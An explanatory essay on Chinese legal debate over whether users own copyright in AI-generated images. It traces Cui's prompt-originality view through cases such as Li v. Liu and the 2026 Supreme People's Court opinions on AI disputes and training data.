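Cui's earliest known article on generative AI is 人工智能生成物中用户的独创性贡献, on what users contribute to the originality of AI-generated works. The bimonthly journal *China Copyright* (中国版权) published it in its sixth issue of 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. Cui had already written about how much choice makes a typeface or a sports broadcast original, and, judging by its title, this article addresses a similar question about people who type instructions into a model. A brief search found no text in which Cui explains the move to AI, and no lectures or interviews on the subject from Cui's time as dean.

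Later articles that cite this one summarize Cui's argument only briefly. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, a study of whether the copyright rules for photographs can apply to AI images, counts Cui among the scholars who think that AI output can be a work and that the user owns the copyright. They reason that designing and revising prompts can show originality. The group also includes Cui's colleague Jiang Ge. Because the description covers several authors, it may leave out qualifications that Cui made.

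In 2024 Cui discussed the same question with Zhu Ge, Wang Qian and Zhang Huyue in *China Law Review*. Wang is one of the best-known opponents of protection. One participant suggested lowering the originality standard for AI output further, and one said that comparing the model's contribution with the user's is meaningless in copyright law. *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (Wan Yong and Li Yalan, 2026) repeats both remarks without naming the speakers, so it is unclear whether Cui made either of them.

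### From photographs to prompts

Chinese regulations require an author to "directly produce" the work. When a prompt contains only ideas and the model does the drawing, it is doubtful that the user meets this requirement.

Photography once posed a similar problem, because light and chemicals form the picture. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Sarony had arranged the pose, clothes, draperies and light before the camera recorded them, and the court held that the photograph was original because of those arrangements.

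Zhang Jinping infers that someone who secretly photographs a scene arranged by another photographer infringes copyright, even if they choose the framing, focus and exposure themselves. Zhang cites Cui's 2014 copyright casebook and a 1914 American judgment for this point. The photographer who lost the American case had sold the copyright in a picture, then photographed the same model in almost the same pose two years later.

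If arranging a scene can count as expression, a detailed prompt might count too. This could be how Cui got from photographs to AI, though that is a guess based on one page reference. The comparison has a weakness that Zhang discusses at length. Sarony's arrangement was visible in the studio before the camera mechanically recorded it, whereas a prompt consists of words and the model supplies most of the visual detail.

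Zhang opposed protection in 2023 but now favours it, partly because court cases show more clearly what users do. Zhang would grant protection only if users made reasonable efforts to control the result and the main elements they chose actually appear in it. A picture produced in one attempt from a standard prompt template would not qualify.

### Four versions of one image

The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* on 27 November 2023, at about the time Cui's article came out. Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Liu had used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem online. Li entered prompts for what the picture should contain, such as a Japanese idol and a cool pose, and negative prompts for what it should not, such as "painting" and "cartoon". The program produced one picture at a time. After seeing the first, Li revised the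 instructions three times and used the fourth.

The court held that the picture was a work and that Li owned the copyright, and it awarded Li 500 yuan. It accepted that Li had not specified each line or colour exactly, but found that Li had designed the figure through the prompts, set the composition through the program's settings, and selected the final version. The court compared this with a smartphone photograph, which can still be a work although the phone does much of what photographers used to do.

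The picture would very probably qualify under the position that Zhang attributes to Cui, because Li both designed and revised the prompts. The individual rounds of prompting could still differ in value. "Japanese idol" alone is an idea that thousands of pictures could share. Combining a particular figure with a pose, clothes and lighting narrows the possibilities, and changing the pose because the first one looked stiff narrows them further.

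Rerunning an unchanged prompt for a better picture adds nothing to the design. The user still chooses among the results, though, and the court in *Li v. Liu* gave some weight to the final choice. Zhang's summary mentions only the design and revision of prompts, so it is unclear whether Cui would also count selection. The answer could decide the case of a user who wrote one short prompt and picked the best of fifty pictures.

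### Proof of the creative process

In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a copyright claim over images of an artistic chair that the claimant had made with the image generator Midjourney. The court accepted that AI-generated images can be works. But the claimant could not produce the prompts and steps behind these images, so the court could not find that they reflected original choices and changes. It applied much the same test as the court in *Li v. Liu* but reached the opposite result.

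A court in Wuhan applied the test to a claimant with better evidence, who had supplied the prompts and settings and documented the whole process. The court found that the prompts corresponded to elements and effects in the picture, and it upheld the copyright.

In a later case, the Beijing Internet Court also required records, rejecting a claim by a user who had kept no evidence of the original process and offered only a reconstruction. Such a reconstruction proves little, because the same prompt can produce a different picture each time and developers keep changing their models. Stable Diffusion can often reproduce a picture exactly, but only with the same model version and all the original settings.

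These decisions are compatible with the view attributed to Cui. If the originality comes from designing and revising prompts, the finished picture is poor evidence of it, since a one-line request can produce a picture as polished as one that took forty rounds of revision. Supporters of protection disagree about the consequences. Jiang argues that users have no duty to preserve evidence, because this would make licensing and lawsuits more expensive. Zhang would require records in a dispute but says that copyright arises automatically. Automatic copyright probably makes little difference to users who have kept no records, because they will find it hard to enforce.

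Records also help establish what the copyright covers. A user who specified the figure and the light but left the background to the model should have no claim against someone who copies only the background. The American copyright scholar Mark Lemley has warned that if the originality is in the prompt, copying the prompt might infringe even when the new picture looks different, while someone who made a nearly identical picture with another prompt might not infringe.

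The Zhangjiagang court faced part of this problem because the defendant had consulted rough prompts that the claimant had published online. It compared the two sides' prompts first, then their images. Zhang would instead ask first whether ordinary viewers find the images similar, then have experienced users compare the prompts. That order seems better because customers buy the picture and rarely see the prompt.

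### Does the user or the model decide?

曹 (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, argues against supporters of copyright protection for AI-generated works but observes that they seem to be gaining the upper hand in Chinese courts and scholarship. Wan and Li argue for protection in detail. They divide the making of an image into three steps: the user decides on a prompt, the model determines what the picture looks like, and the user decides whether to keep it.

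Wan and Li argue that the second step determines the expression. They see the prompt as only preparation for that step, like the advice and materials that Chinese regulations exclude from authorship. In their view, the user's final choice does not make the user an author either, because the picture already exists by then, just as a publisher does not become the author of a manuscript by accepting it.

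They also don't think that longer prompts or more rounds would change this. They consider a more detailed prompt to be a more specific order, and compare professional prompt writers to professionals who choose dishes for restaurant guests. They quote their own earlier article, which likens repeated attempts to picking up leaves until a good one turns up, rather than making a leaf. The US Copyright Office has been similarly strict. It refused to register a Midjourney picture that Jason Allen said had taken 624 prompts, and Allen sued in 2024.

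Wan and Li accept that someone can be the author of a painting that another person paints, provided the painter follows exact directions and makes no choices. They think a photographer also has enough control, because a photograph of a mountain shows that mountain from the chosen angle and distance. A user's instructions to an image model always leave some choices open. Wan and Li conclude that the user's claim to authorship weakens as models become more autonomous.

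The search found no direct reply by Cui. But the view attributed to Cui emphasizes revision, which exposes a weakness in the three-step argument, since that argument describes a single round. A user who rejects a picture and rewrites the prompt to correct it does more than a publisher who accepts or declines a manuscript. Wan and Li answer that each new round starts from a picture the model made, so the user is only asking for changes to the model's work. This is a fair point about the first picture, but it is less persuasive once the user has specified most of what matters in the image over many rounds.

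The claim about autonomy is also doubtful. A more capable model may follow detailed instructions more exactly and so make fewer choices of its own. Wan and Li acknowledge that tools differ in how well they understand and carry out instructions, and they allow for exceptional cases. A court could therefore examine how closely a particular model followed a particular user's instructions, roughly as the Wuhan court did.

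Copyright is easier to settle when the user supplies a drawing. Wan and Li cite Cui's 2023 article to show that the main AI drawing tools let users upload a draft for the model to modify. They would protect any elements of the user's drawing that remain recognisable in the result, because the drawing was already a work. The US Copyright Office takes the same view. If the model changes the drawing beyond recognition, Wan and Li treat the result like a picture made from instructions alone. They do not report what Cui concluded about such pictures.

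The two sides also disagree about incentives. Zhang argues that AI images already have commercial value and that copyright would encourage people to make them. A court in Changshu, also in Jiangsu, protected an AI artist's picture that a property developer had used without permission. Wan and Li reply that copyright only needs to avoid obstructing AI, because AI already saves users from having to learn to draw or hire an artist. The Changshu case shows that an AI picture can be worth copying, but it is weak evidence that the artist needed copyright as an incentive to make the picture.

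### Training data and the 2026 opinions

The search found no statement by Cui on whether developers may use copyrighted works as training data without permission. Cui designed the limited exclusive right in data for collections that copyright does not protect, so it doesn't resolve this question.

The Supreme People's Court addressed AI disputes in its opinions of 7 September 2026. 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, describes the opinions and a commentary that officials of the court's research office published the same day. When AI output infringes copyright, judges should consider the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's involvement, the precautions taken and the profits to decide how far the developer, the provider and the user are responsible.

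A developer that denies infringement must provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. A lawsuit about one infringing picture could therefore force a developer to disclose much of its training process.

The opinions are more definite about patents than about copyright. Under them, a person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. A similar rule for pictures would support the position attributed to Cui, but the court did not adopt one. According to the commentary, a work must have a human creator, originality and some form of expression, and judges and scholars disagree about whether AI output can meet these requirements. The commentary also states that no foreign precedent exists for a rule on the question. Britain, however, created a category of "computer-generated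 works" in 1988. Lower courts may still follow *Li v. Liu* or depart from it.

The court also left open whether unlicensed training is lawful. 安 reports that some people consulted during the drafting wanted to treat training as fair use or as non-infringing. They compared it to human learning and said that it does not usually reproduce the works or interfere with their normal use. They also thought that seeking permission from many scattered owners would cost too much.

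Others objected that models can sometimes reproduce works from their training data or generate content that competes with them. They wanted the law to distinguish between kinds of training, such as commercial and non-commercial, and thought the existing fair use provisions covered none of them. The court plans to clarify the unsettled questions once it has more experience with such cases.
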